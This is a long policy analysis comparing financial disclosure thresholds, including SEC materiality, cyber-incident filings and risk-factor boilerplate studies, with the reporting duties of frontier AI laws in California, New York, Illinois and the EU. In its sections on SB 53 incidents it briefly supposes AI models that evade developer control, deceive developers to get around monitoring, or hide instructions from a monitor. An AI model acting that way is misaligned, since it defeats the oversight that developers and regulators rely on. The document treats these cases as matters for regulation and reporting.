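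Over ten years, Microsoft bought 76 private companies without disclosing any of the acquisition agreements, including those for two deals that led to $13 billion in write-offs. Berkshire Hathaway, which owns insurers, railways and utilities, went five years without disclosing any individual lawsuit. Georgiev presumes that both companies judged these matters immaterial, which would have been legal. He adds that the standard favors large companies, because smaller rivals have to disclose deals and lawsuits that a larger company can keep private.

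He proposes keeping materiality but adding fixed dollar thresholds, updated regularly, as a backstop. Companies would then have to disclose anything large in absolute terms, even if it was small relative to their size. The case studies support his claim that large matters go undisclosed, but they are weaker evidence that investors would have decided differently with the information. Fixed thresholds would also make companies disclose trivial matters, since a $300,000 fine doesn't matter to a Berkshire Hathaway shareholder.

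That objection is much weaker when the reader isn't an investor. People who live near a polluted site care about the pollution, whatever share of the company's assets the fine represents. An AI developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could consider a harm financially immaterial even if the harm killed many people. A severity threshold for AI should therefore be set in absolute terms, such as deaths or total damage, and shouldn't rise with the developer's size.

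The SEC is moving the other way. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, has ordered a comprehensive review of Regulation S-K, which he says produces "a plethora of undisputably immaterial information" (*SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). Mondaq reports that one commissioner has suggested raising another fixed threshold, the $120,000 above which a company must disclose dealings with insiders and their relatives, to bring it closer to materiality. The SEC (2026) proposed changes in November, but they concern executive pay, not lawsuits.

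### Companies that reported cyberattacks too early

Before December 2023, the SEC had no rule specifically about reporting cyberattacks. It relied on companies' general duties and on guidance that its staff had published in 2011. One commissioner thought this was enough, voted against a new rule, and explained her vote in a dissent titled *Harming Investors and Helping Hackers* (Peirce, 2023).

The new rule, which took effect on 18 December 2023, requires companies to report material cyber incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for major events that must be disclosed before the next quarterly report. A company has four business days to file, counted from when it decides the incident is material rather than from the attack, as Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains. The company must describe the incident's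 nature, scope, timing, and actual or likely impact.

The incident has already happened, so the uncertainty is about how bad it is. The deadline for disclosing it runs from the company's own decision, so one might expect companies to delay that decision, although the SEC requires them to make it promptly.

Eleven companies reported incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K in the first hundred days or so, and they tended to file before they had analysed the financial impact, according to Debevoise's *100 Days of Cybersecurity Incident Reporting on Form 8-K* (2024). The law firm's later review, *Key Takeaways from a Year of Cybersecurity Incident Reporting on Form 8-K* (Debevoise, 2025), describes a flurry of filings in early 2024 which stated that the incident had not materially affected the company's finances. Companies probably thought an unnecessary filing would harm them less than a late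 one.

In *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents* (May 2024), Gerding, the head of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, asked companies to use a different part of the form, such as Item 8.01 ("Other Events"), instead of Item 1.05 for incidents that were immaterial or that they hadn't yet assessed. He argued that if companies put everything under Item 1.05, investors might mistake immaterial incidents for material ones "and vice versa" (quoted by Jenner & Block).

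Gerding left the threshold unchanged but advised companies to file voluntary disclosures under a separate item. Companies quickly followed his advice. By February 2025, 28 companies had used Item 8.01 since his statement, compared with 26 that had used Item 1.05 since the rule began, according to *Cyber Disclosure* (2025). By May 2026, Debevoise had counted 50 companies under Item 8.01 and 29 under Item 1.05, as ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) reports. Most incidents that companies first reported voluntarily were never later found to be material.

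The label does seem informative. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found that recent filings, particularly those under Item 1.05, gave more detail about the affected systems and data. But companies also use Item 8.01 for other news, such as clinical trial results and mergers, so an investor who wants the early warnings has to search for them.

*SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets*, a doctoral thesis (Bell, 2026), provides the best evidence on how informative the disclosures are. After the rule, companies were more likely to report a breach on Form 8-K, and investors learned of breaches far sooner after they were discovered. The first reports became shorter and less specific, but they were more likely to discuss materiality and to have a follow-up. Share prices reacted more strongly to these forms than to other breach announcements, even after Bell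 controlled for severity.

Bell concludes that the rule made disclosure faster and more informative. Her evidence for speed is more direct. The stronger share-price reaction appeared both before and after the rule, so the rule may have helped mainly by moving news into a channel that investors already watched. Her findings on timing compare breaches before and after the rule, so a change in the kinds of attack could explain some of the difference.

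*Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (Dolphin, Dursun and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 292,984 filings from January 2022 to June 2026 by what had happened rather than by item number. The model labelled 309 as cyber incidents, of which only 48 were filed under Item 1.05. Since the rule took effect, about two-thirds of the incident filings have been made under other items.

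Those figures imply about 165 incident filings in the two years before the rule and about 145 in the two and a half years after it, so the total doesn't seem to have risen. Bell's result could still be right, because she asks how companies reported the breaches they had, and the number of breaches may have changed. The labels are also imperfect; a stronger model judged about 73% of all the labels in the study correct.

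Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, looked at share prices after 54 filings under Item 1.05. Prices fell by an average of 3.07% from the day before the filing to five trading days after it. Companies worth less than $2 billion lost 7.49%, while larger ones gained 0.43%. The filings evidently contained news about small companies, but Block didn't subtract movements in the wider market or compare the filings with incidents reported elsewhere. He also counted repeat filings by the same company as separate incidents, though some may have been updates. His results therefore can't show whether materiality is the right threshold.

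Another part of the 2023 rule has no trigger and requires every company to describe in its annual report how it manages cyber risk, whether or not anyone has attacked it. Haapamäki and Sihvonen studied 3,440 companies' reports from the first year and found that companies disclosed more but investors hardly reacted, according to Aalto University.

Banks want the SEC to abolish both parts. On 10 April 2026, five trade associations asked it to abolish them, or else to narrow them and protect companies from liability for forward-looking statements (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). One of the five, the community bankers' association ICBA (2026), says that published details can serve as "a roadmap for threat actors". The SEC does not appear to have proposed abolishing Item 1.05 by early December 2026, and companies still use it. River Financial,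 a bank, filed under it on 25 June and then amended the filing three times, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide to the item.

The bankers object that disclosure would help hackers, much as lawyers told the FASB that it would help plaintiffs. But *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (Pape, 2026) reported in June that the same groups are asking Congress to keep a law that lets companies share information about threats confidentially, so they object only to making the information public.

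## Studies of boilerplate in risk disclosures

Since 2005, the SEC has required public companies to list their risk factors in every annual report. This requirement is older and much broader than the one to describe cyber risk each year, but it also has no trigger. A risk factor is a warning about something that might go wrong, such as a new competitor, a change in the law or a fall in demand. The original rule required companies to disclose "the most significant factors that make the company speculative or risky", as quoted by Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*. According to Katten's *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability*, the current version requires "material factors" and lets companies put generic risks at the end under a separate heading.

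The rule doesn't ask companies to say how likely each risk is. Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2013) report in *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* that, according to critics, companies therefore list every risk they can think of. Much of the result is boilerplate, risk language so general that it would fit almost any company and changes little from year to year. For example, Eagle Materials, which makes building materials, warned that economic and market conditions could affect the value of its pension assets. An SEC reviewer told the company that this was "too broad and generic".

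### Phrases, names and share prices

The working paper *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) detects boilerplate by comparing the three-word phrases in a company's risk factors with those used by other companies in its industry. It treats a phrase as common if between 10% and 90% of the companies in the industry use it. A sentence is standardised if at least ten of its phrases, or at least 10% of them, are common. The company's score is the percentage of words in its risk factors that are in standardised sentences.

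This measure doesn't distinguish copying from shared experience. Ten airlines that warn about fuel prices in similar words may all be right. A company could also lower its score by rephrasing a stock warning, without telling readers anything new.

Researchers can also compare a company's risk disclosures with those from the year before. Unchanged text may be out of date, but it may also describe a risk that hasn't changed, and new wording may add no new information.

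Hope and colleagues instead measured how specific the text is. They used software to count names of people, places and organisations, along with dates, times, percentages and sums of money, and divided the count by the number of words. "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" scores higher than a sentence about an unnamed region and supplier. The average company had about five specific terms per 100 words. To check the measure, the researchers asked accounting students to rate 95 risk-factor sections for specificity. The students' ratings correlated only moderately with the software's scores, at 0.51.

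The measure would work badly for AI because it scores a disclosure on its names, dates and numbers, whether or not they relate to a danger. "Our model can help a novice make a nerve agent" would score zero because it contains none of these, while "We opened an office in Dublin in March 2026" would score well.

The correlation between the working paper's measures of standardised and non-specific language was only 22%, so a company can appear to use a lot of boilerplate on one measure but not on the other.

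Market reaction is a more direct test of whether readers learned anything. Hope and colleagues measured how far a company's share price moved in the three days around the filing, after adjusting for movements in the wider market. They ignored the direction of the move, since a clear warning can reassure investors as well as alarm them. But an accurate warning produces no reaction if investors already know about the risk, or if the harm would fall entirely on other people.

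### What investors learned from risk factors

Early studies found that the new sections were informative. Campbell and colleagues counted risk-related words and found that companies facing greater risk disclosed more, and that companies wrote more about the kinds of risk they faced. Companies that disclosed more than expected went on to have more volatile share prices, even after the researchers allowed for past volatility.

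Hope and colleagues studied 14,865 annual reports filed from 2006 to 2011 and found that share prices moved more when risk factors were more specific. The effect was small. A one-standard-deviation increase in specificity was associated with an extra movement of 0.08 percentage points, compared with an average movement of 4%. Dates and sums of money contributed most, while the names of people, places and organisations had no significant effect.

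As a check, they also assigned each company's 2006 specificity score to its reports from 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required the section, and the effect disappeared. This makes it less likely that the score simply identifies companies whose shares always move a lot when they file.

Companies that spent more on research and development wrote less specific risk factors, as Verrecchia's model of disclosure costs would predict. The market responded to specificity only at companies with no research spending, but the difference between companies with and without such spending was statistically significant only for trading volume. AI developers spend heavily on research, so they may have similar reasons to be vague.

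Specific text also seems to have helped professional analysts. Analysts at Morgan Stanley publish an optimistic, a middle and a pessimistic valuation of each company. A wide gap between the extremes should mean that the share price is likely to end up far from the middle valuation. Across 627 cases, Hope and colleagues found that a wide gap predicted this only for companies with highly specific risk factors. All the valuations came from one bank, which makes them comparable but the result harder to generalise.

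Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019), in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, found that these benefits faded. Share, option and bond prices reacted to unexpected risk factors in 2006–2008, but significantly less in 2009–2014. The link between risk factors and a company's later risk of bankruptcy also weakened. Hope and colleagues pooled years from both periods, so their result is compatible with a decline.

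Beatty and colleagues found that the decline came from new warnings rather than those companies repeated every year. This suggests that companies had started adding warnings that gave investors little information. However, the comparison has no control group, and investors may have been unusually alert to risk as the financial crisis began.

Some later evidence is more favourable and suggests that readers still notice when a company changes its risk factors. *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* tracked individual risk factors instead of counting words, and found that investors were less uncertain about a company's risk when its risk factors had changed more. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* found that companies that updated their risk factors between annual reports had lower share returns around the filing than companies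 that didn't.

### Why companies warn about everything

The US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects companies from some lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, provided they attach "meaningful" cautionary language. If the warnings are good enough, a judge will often dismiss the case early. In its report on the law, Congress stated that boilerplate would not qualify and that companies should list only important factors, but the law doesn't define "meaningful".

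Suppose adding a warning costs $2,000 in lawyer's time, and leaving it out would cost the company $10 million if the risk came true and shareholders sued. By the formula p* = C/B, the company should add any warning with more than a 0.02% chance of preventing that loss. Moving the warning to the top of the list would add little protection and might show plaintiffs what managers worried about most. The company therefore gains by listing every risk and has little reason to rank them.

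Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021) tested whether courts and regulators penalise long, generic text. According to the 2018 working paper version, they read more than 500 court opinions. When judges found a company's warnings inadequate, their most common reason was that the company had left out a material risk. One judge approved of Motorola's risk factors partly for "extending beyond eight pages". Another accepted a company's warnings because they were "virtually identical" to language an earlier court had approved.

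The statistical tests covered 144 lawsuits and 231 annual reports. Judges were 7.6% less likely to find a risk disclosure inadequate if it was at the 75th percentile for length rather than the 25th, and 13.7% less likely for the same difference in vagueness. These figures apply only to companies that shareholders had already sued. The researchers caution that the relationship may not be causal, because the longer and vaguer disclosures may have been better in unmeasured ways.

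The SEC tells companies to be specific, but across 33,725 annual reports, its staff were only about 0.5% less likely to send a critical letter when a company's risk factors used its industry's standard phrases. Phrases common to companies in every industry made no difference, and neither did length. The staff seem to judge a company's text partly by what its competitors write.

Cazier and colleagues found that after a judge accepts a company's risk-factor wording, others in its industry copy it more often and companies write longer risk factors. A director at a Big Four accounting firm told the researchers that his firm keeps a database of risk factors to help clients write their own. Choi, Gulati, Liu and Pritchard studied the pandemic warnings of 3,000 companies from 2020 to 2023 and found "follow the leader" copying, according to Allen Matkins' *Boilerplate Risk Factors*.

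Nelson and Pritchard (2014) found in *Carrot or Stick?* that companies at greater risk of litigation disclosed more risk factors, updated them more and wrote them more readably, so fear of lawsuits doesn't always make warnings worse. Generic warnings also don't fully protect companies. Bloomberg Law's *Treat Risk Disclosures as Opinions to Clean Up Fraud Challenges* explains that American courts disagree about whether a company misleads investors when it warns that something might happen after it already has. The SEC accused Mylan of doing this.

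These studies measured the length and wording of risk factors, not whether each risk was material, so they explain only indirectly why companies disclose immaterial matters. One clue comes from the working paper's random sample of 200 SEC letters about risk factors. The SEC asked the company to add a risk in 57 letters and to remove a risk in 7. A company that reads such letters would conclude that an unnecessary warning is safer than a missing one. Companies seem to have reasoned similarly when they filed reports on cyberattacks that turned out to be immaterial.

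The lists also change slowly. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Limited Risk Disclosure Updates Despite Political and Economic Volatility* (2026) reports that more than half of companies used the same number of headings for five years running. The average company had about five headings with six risk factors under each, and many of the headings were very generic.

### How annual reports describe AI risks

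AI is a recent addition to these lists. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 American annual reports and found that the share of companies mentioning AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. Among the large companies in the S&P 500, the share reached 72% in 2025, according to The Conference Board (2025).

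In the reports for 2024, 26% of companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business, while only 7% mentioned it in the description but not among their risks. Some of the 26% may have copied a fashionable warning, but a bank that makes no AI products can still lose money to AI-assisted fraud. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also read 444 sentences from 50 companies and found that many disclosures were generic or gave no details of mitigation, though they didn't count how many.

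Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, measured boilerplate in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 British companies. They used a language model to classify passages as boilerplate, moderate or substantive. A boilerplate passage could appear in any report, such as "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business". A moderate passage names an area, such as the cost of complying with AI regulation, but doesn't explain how the harm would arise or what the company is doing about it. A substantive passage explains both, such as a statement that the company has set aside £5 million to bring three named systems into line with a law by a certain date.

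| Year | Reports that mention AI as a risk | Reports with mainly substantive AI risk disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 2023 | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| 2024 | 30.4% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 41.2% | 4.3% |

Of the 643 reports that mentioned AI risk in 2025, about 10% were substantive, 79% moderate and 11% boilerplate. By this definition, most AI risk language is more than boilerplate but doesn't tell readers enough to judge the danger. The 10% figure also roughly estimates the share of companies that name a concrete mitigation. This estimate is probably too low, because Jaworski and Sutton classified each report by its most common type of passage. A report with one detailed passage and five vaguer ones counts as moderate.

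The same companies were more open about their use of AI, and 34% of the reports that described it did so substantively. This makes it harder to blame the format of annual reports for the vagueness about risk. Jaworski and Sutton suggest that companies may lack the internal processes to be specific, may mention AI mainly to show regulators that they have thought about it, or may fear liability. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

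British companies almost never described harm that AI had already caused. The language model flagged seven of 9,821 reports, and when the researchers checked those seven by hand, only four described a real incident.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, started from AI incidents instead, much as Billings and colleagues started from court dockets. They collected 9,001 incidents from public databases and matched 1,901 of them to SEC filings by the companies that had provided or used the AI system involved. They sorted incidents and warnings into the same 24 types of risk, then checked whether the company had warned about the incident's type of risk beforehand or did so in its next report.

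In half of the cases, the company did neither. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Filings by Alphabet, Google's parent company, covered the type of risk in the chatbot case but not in the news case.

The 50% coverage figure is generous, because almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%). In 845 cases, a company had warned about the type of risk before the incident and did so again in its next report. The table shows what companies did with the warning in those cases.

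| Company's response after the incident | Share of the 845 cases |
|---|---|
| Left the warning unchanged | 45% |
| Changed the wording but added nothing about the risk | 44% |
| Added information about the type of risk | 8% |
| Mentioned the technology, product or harm involved | 3% |
| Reported the incident itself | 1% |

The second row shows why comparing a disclosure with last year's text can mislead. A measure based on changed words would count those 368 revisions as new information.

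Companies list many risks to themselves, but consistently very few that would fall mainly on other people. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. To test whether chance could explain the gap, Allmendinger and colleagues randomly reassigned the types of risk among each company's incidents in a given year. Companies would then have warned in advance about 54% of system failures and 29% of harms to society, but they actually did so for 62% and 1%.

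A missing warning isn't necessarily a violation, since many of the incidents were probably too small to matter to an investor in Alphabet. The databases also rely on news coverage, and the study excludes companies that don't file with the SEC, such as OpenAI. General warnings may still have some value. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study by Jiang and colleagues in which share prices reacted less to an incident if the company had disclosed the risk.

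### A low threshold or none at all

The risk-factor rule lets a company list a risk without working out or stating how likely it is, even though materiality depends partly on probability under the test in *Basic v. Levinson*. Even a low probability threshold, such as 1%, would require the company to estimate how likely each risk is and leave out those below the threshold. Long lists of vague warnings therefore don't show that the disclosure threshold is too low.

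The evidence points more towards the missing threshold. The 2005 rule required only the "most significant" risks, which is a high bar on paper, but companies still wrote long lists. The three-tier rule for uncertain losses sets a low threshold, yet companies disclosed only 3% of the lawsuits on court dockets, so a low threshold evidently doesn't have to produce too many warnings.

Companies' warnings about cyber risk used to be associated with later breaches, according to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite. The association weakened after the SEC published guidance in 2011, because companies began to disclose the risk regardless of how exposed they were. The American Accounting Association's *Do Risk Summaries Actually Help Investors Understand Financial Risks?* notes that the SEC has since tried to make risk factors easier to read by requiring a two-page summary if they exceed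 15 pages. Companies still don't have to give probabilities.

The two rules differ in their legal incentives as well as their thresholds, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the threshold. A note about a lawsuit can help the plaintiff, while a risk factor can help the company in court. No study here varied the threshold while keeping the legal protection the same, so companies may over-warn more because of that protection than because there is no probability threshold. Low thresholds also have drawbacks, since Fanning's experiment found that companies could use one as an excuse to play down serious risks. If an AI law gave developers legal protection for every harm they mentioned, they would have a reason to list every conceivable harm, whether the threshold was 1% or 20%.

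## What AI laws require developers to disclose, and when

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose severe risks. These laws describe likelihood in words, as accounting rules do, and none sets a probability at which disclosure becomes mandatory. The three state laws do use numbers to define severity.

California acted first, and the other two states copied much of its law. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

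### Severity in numbers, likelihood in words

SB 53 is about "catastrophic risk". It defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
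- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The number of victims in SB 53's threshold was a political choice. In July 2025, an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee gave the threshold as more than 100 deaths, and the legislature lowered the number to 50 before passing the bill. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion don't depend on a developer's size, so a larger developer can't treat the same harm as less important. SB 53 also doesn't count investors' losses from falls in share value as property damage.

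The phrase "single incident" lets developers split the severity of a risk as easily as they can split its probability. If a model acting without oversight stole $200 million in each of ten separate thefts, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no theft would reach $1 billion. The developer could argue that the risk was not catastrophic, though a court might treat the thefts as one incident.

SB 53 doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material". A harm can be foreseeable even if it has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, so "material" is the only word that could set a minimum likelihood. In securities law, a fact is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor, but SB 53 doesn't specify whose decisions count. One lawyer could argue that a 0.1% chance of 1,000 deaths is obviously material, and another that a 5% chance is too speculative.

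### Reports that are due whatever the odds

Much of what SB 53 requires doesn't depend on how likely the developer thinks a disaster is. A large developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The framework must describe the capability thresholds the developer uses, but the developer chooses them.

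When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. The report must summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk the developer carried out under its framework, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses.

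In the invented test, biology students planned a hazardous procedure. If a large developer ran this test as part of an assessment under its framework, it must summarise the results when it releases the model, even if it considers the danger small. Because the assessment itself triggers the duty, the rule avoids the problem Towery found with tax reserves, where companies could escape a reporting duty by not reaching the conclusion that triggered it. The developer still decides which tests to run and how much detail to put in a summary.

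A developer also doesn't have to tell the public anything about the model until release, which SB 53 defines as making the model available to a third party for use. A developer can use a model internally for months before then. During this period, SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies in writing. Developers file these summaries confidentially through a portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

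In the other invented example, a developer doubts whether its monitor would catch a harmful plan. That doubt belongs in such a summary because the model writes code inside the company, and SB 53 specifically requires frameworks to cover the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. On the default schedule, though, a developer that finished its assessment the day after filing a summary could wait almost three months to report it.

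The disclosure rules apply less clearly to the students' results if the developer hasn't released the model. The danger comes from outsiders who might misuse the model later, not from internal use, so the developer could reasonably leave the finding out of its confidential summary. It would also have no release to report on. A serious finding about dangerous capabilities could therefore stay inside the company until the model is released.

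Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. IAS 37 has a similar exception for companies in a legal dispute, though it is meant for "extremely rare cases".

SB 53 also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban is useful against a developer that describes a failed test as a success, but much less so against boilerplate such as "advanced AI may pose serious risks," which isn't false.

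Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of its annual revenue, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the law sets no fine for those that don't.

A developer may not punish employees who work on these risks for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about its activities if they have reasonable cause to believe that those activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee could therefore reveal a finding that the developer has no duty to report yet.

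### Which incidents need a victim

Developers of every size must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. SB 53 lists four kinds of incident, and three of them require harm to have happened. The first is unauthorised access to, or alteration or theft of, a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and the third is a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury.

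The remaining kind requires only increased risk. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

If thieves copy the weights of a model that can help design biological weapons, but nobody has been hurt yet, the theft isn't a critical safety incident and SB 53 doesn't require the developer to report it. Yet a report would be most useful between the theft and the first attack. Other laws on data breaches might apply, and the developer might call the police anyway.

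When a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, the developer has 24 hours from learning of the danger to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Read literally, this shorter deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it wouldn't cover the stolen weights either, even if the thieves were about to use them.

Of the incidents defined in SB 53, the one that requires only an increase in risk has the vaguest definition. Suppose a developer's internal coding model hides instructions from its monitor. The developer must decide whether this was deception and whether it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Increases from 0.1% to 0.2% and from 5% to 5.1% both add 0.1 percentage points, but only the first doubles the risk. SB 53 doesn't specify whether to judge the increase in relative or absolute terms.

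There is a good reason to exclude tests designed to provoke deception. A developer that had to file an incident report whenever such a test provoked deception would have less reason to run hard ones. But the exclusion also keeps some of the best early evidence out of incident reports, so it matters more that developers describe those tests properly in their other disclosures.

The public sees little of what developers report. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, though state officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report that combines and anonymises information about the incidents it has reviewed. The public can report incidents too, but Cal OES has to review only the developers' reports.

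### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature originally chose a lower threshold for incidents. The first version of its RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, defined a safety incident as one that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". That definition could have required a developer to report an incident even if nobody was hurt.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after the legislature agreed to change it. She objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January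 2027.

The amendments aligned New York's law with California's SB 53, using the same "foreseeable and material risk" wording and listing the same kinds of incident. These changes made the law more specific mostly by requiring actual harm, which raised the reporting threshold. The law could instead have become more specific by listing events that developers must report before anyone is hurt, such as any theft of a frontier model's weights.

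New York's deadline is much shorter than California's. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, of reasonably believing that it did. The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The "reasonable belief" wording matters because a company could otherwise postpone the deadline by delaying its formal decision, which is a weakness of the SEC's deadline for reporting cyberattacks.

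Reasonable belief is also a kind of likelihood threshold, but it applies to whether an incident has happened. A developer that is fairly sure its model's weights were stolen, and equally sure that nobody has been hurt, does not have to report the theft.

Developers will send their reports to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. They must also send it confidential summaries of risks from internal use. In California a large developer can set its own schedule for these summaries, but in New York the office must agree to any change, according to the text reproduced by IRMI. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

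Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as modelled in significant part on the other two laws. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 hours in urgent cases, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The penalties match New York's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law also bans materially false or misleading statements, except those made in good faith.

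Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside audits. From 1 January 2028, large developers must have an independent auditor examine their models' risks and safeguards every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report and give the state the full report on request.

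An auditor could discover dangerous-capability tests that the developer never described, which would give the state some of the independent evidence that researchers got from court dockets. But Davis Wright Tremaine describes the audits as compliance checks, and much of what a developer must comply with is its own framework, so a developer with very lenient capability thresholds could pass easily.

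### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's figure. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will. Nobody has to judge how dangerous the model is first, so the provider has little room to interpret the trigger in its own favor.

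The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which is closer to the cost-benefit formula than the American laws are. It doesn't set a minimum for either. Systemic risk covers significant effects on the European market through a model's reach, or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This includes many harms that would not meet California's definition, such as large-scale manipulation of voters.

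Providers must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". These are incidents that directly or indirectly lead to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, so Europe's severity threshold is far lower than in California's definition of catastrophic risk. But the Act, like most of SB 53's incident list, requires a report only after harm has occurred.

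The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show some other way that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign. The code sets the deadline for an initial incident report according to the type of harm:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights
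- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The second deadline would cover the stolen weights that SB 53 doesn't, because a serious breach must be reported even if no one is harmed. These periods start when the provider learns that its model was involved. A provider must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm, so it can't wait for proof.

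Signatories to the code must give the AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the European market. They must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they can choose the format, from a one-word score such as "moderate" to a range of percentages matched with a range of damage in euros. Since one company can answer in words and another in numbers, the AI Office could struggle to compare their estimates. The code is the only one of these documents that requires developers to estimate how likely a disaster is. The public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

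The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Under the Act as adopted, the Commission could fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, starting on 2 August 2026. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, about a hundred times the largest fine for a single violation in New York.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
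|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Likelihood of risk | "Foreseeable and material" | Same | Closely follows California | Probability combined with severity, no minimum |
| Severity of risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Same | Closely follows California | Significant effect on the market or society, no number |
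| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency and attorney general | AI Office |
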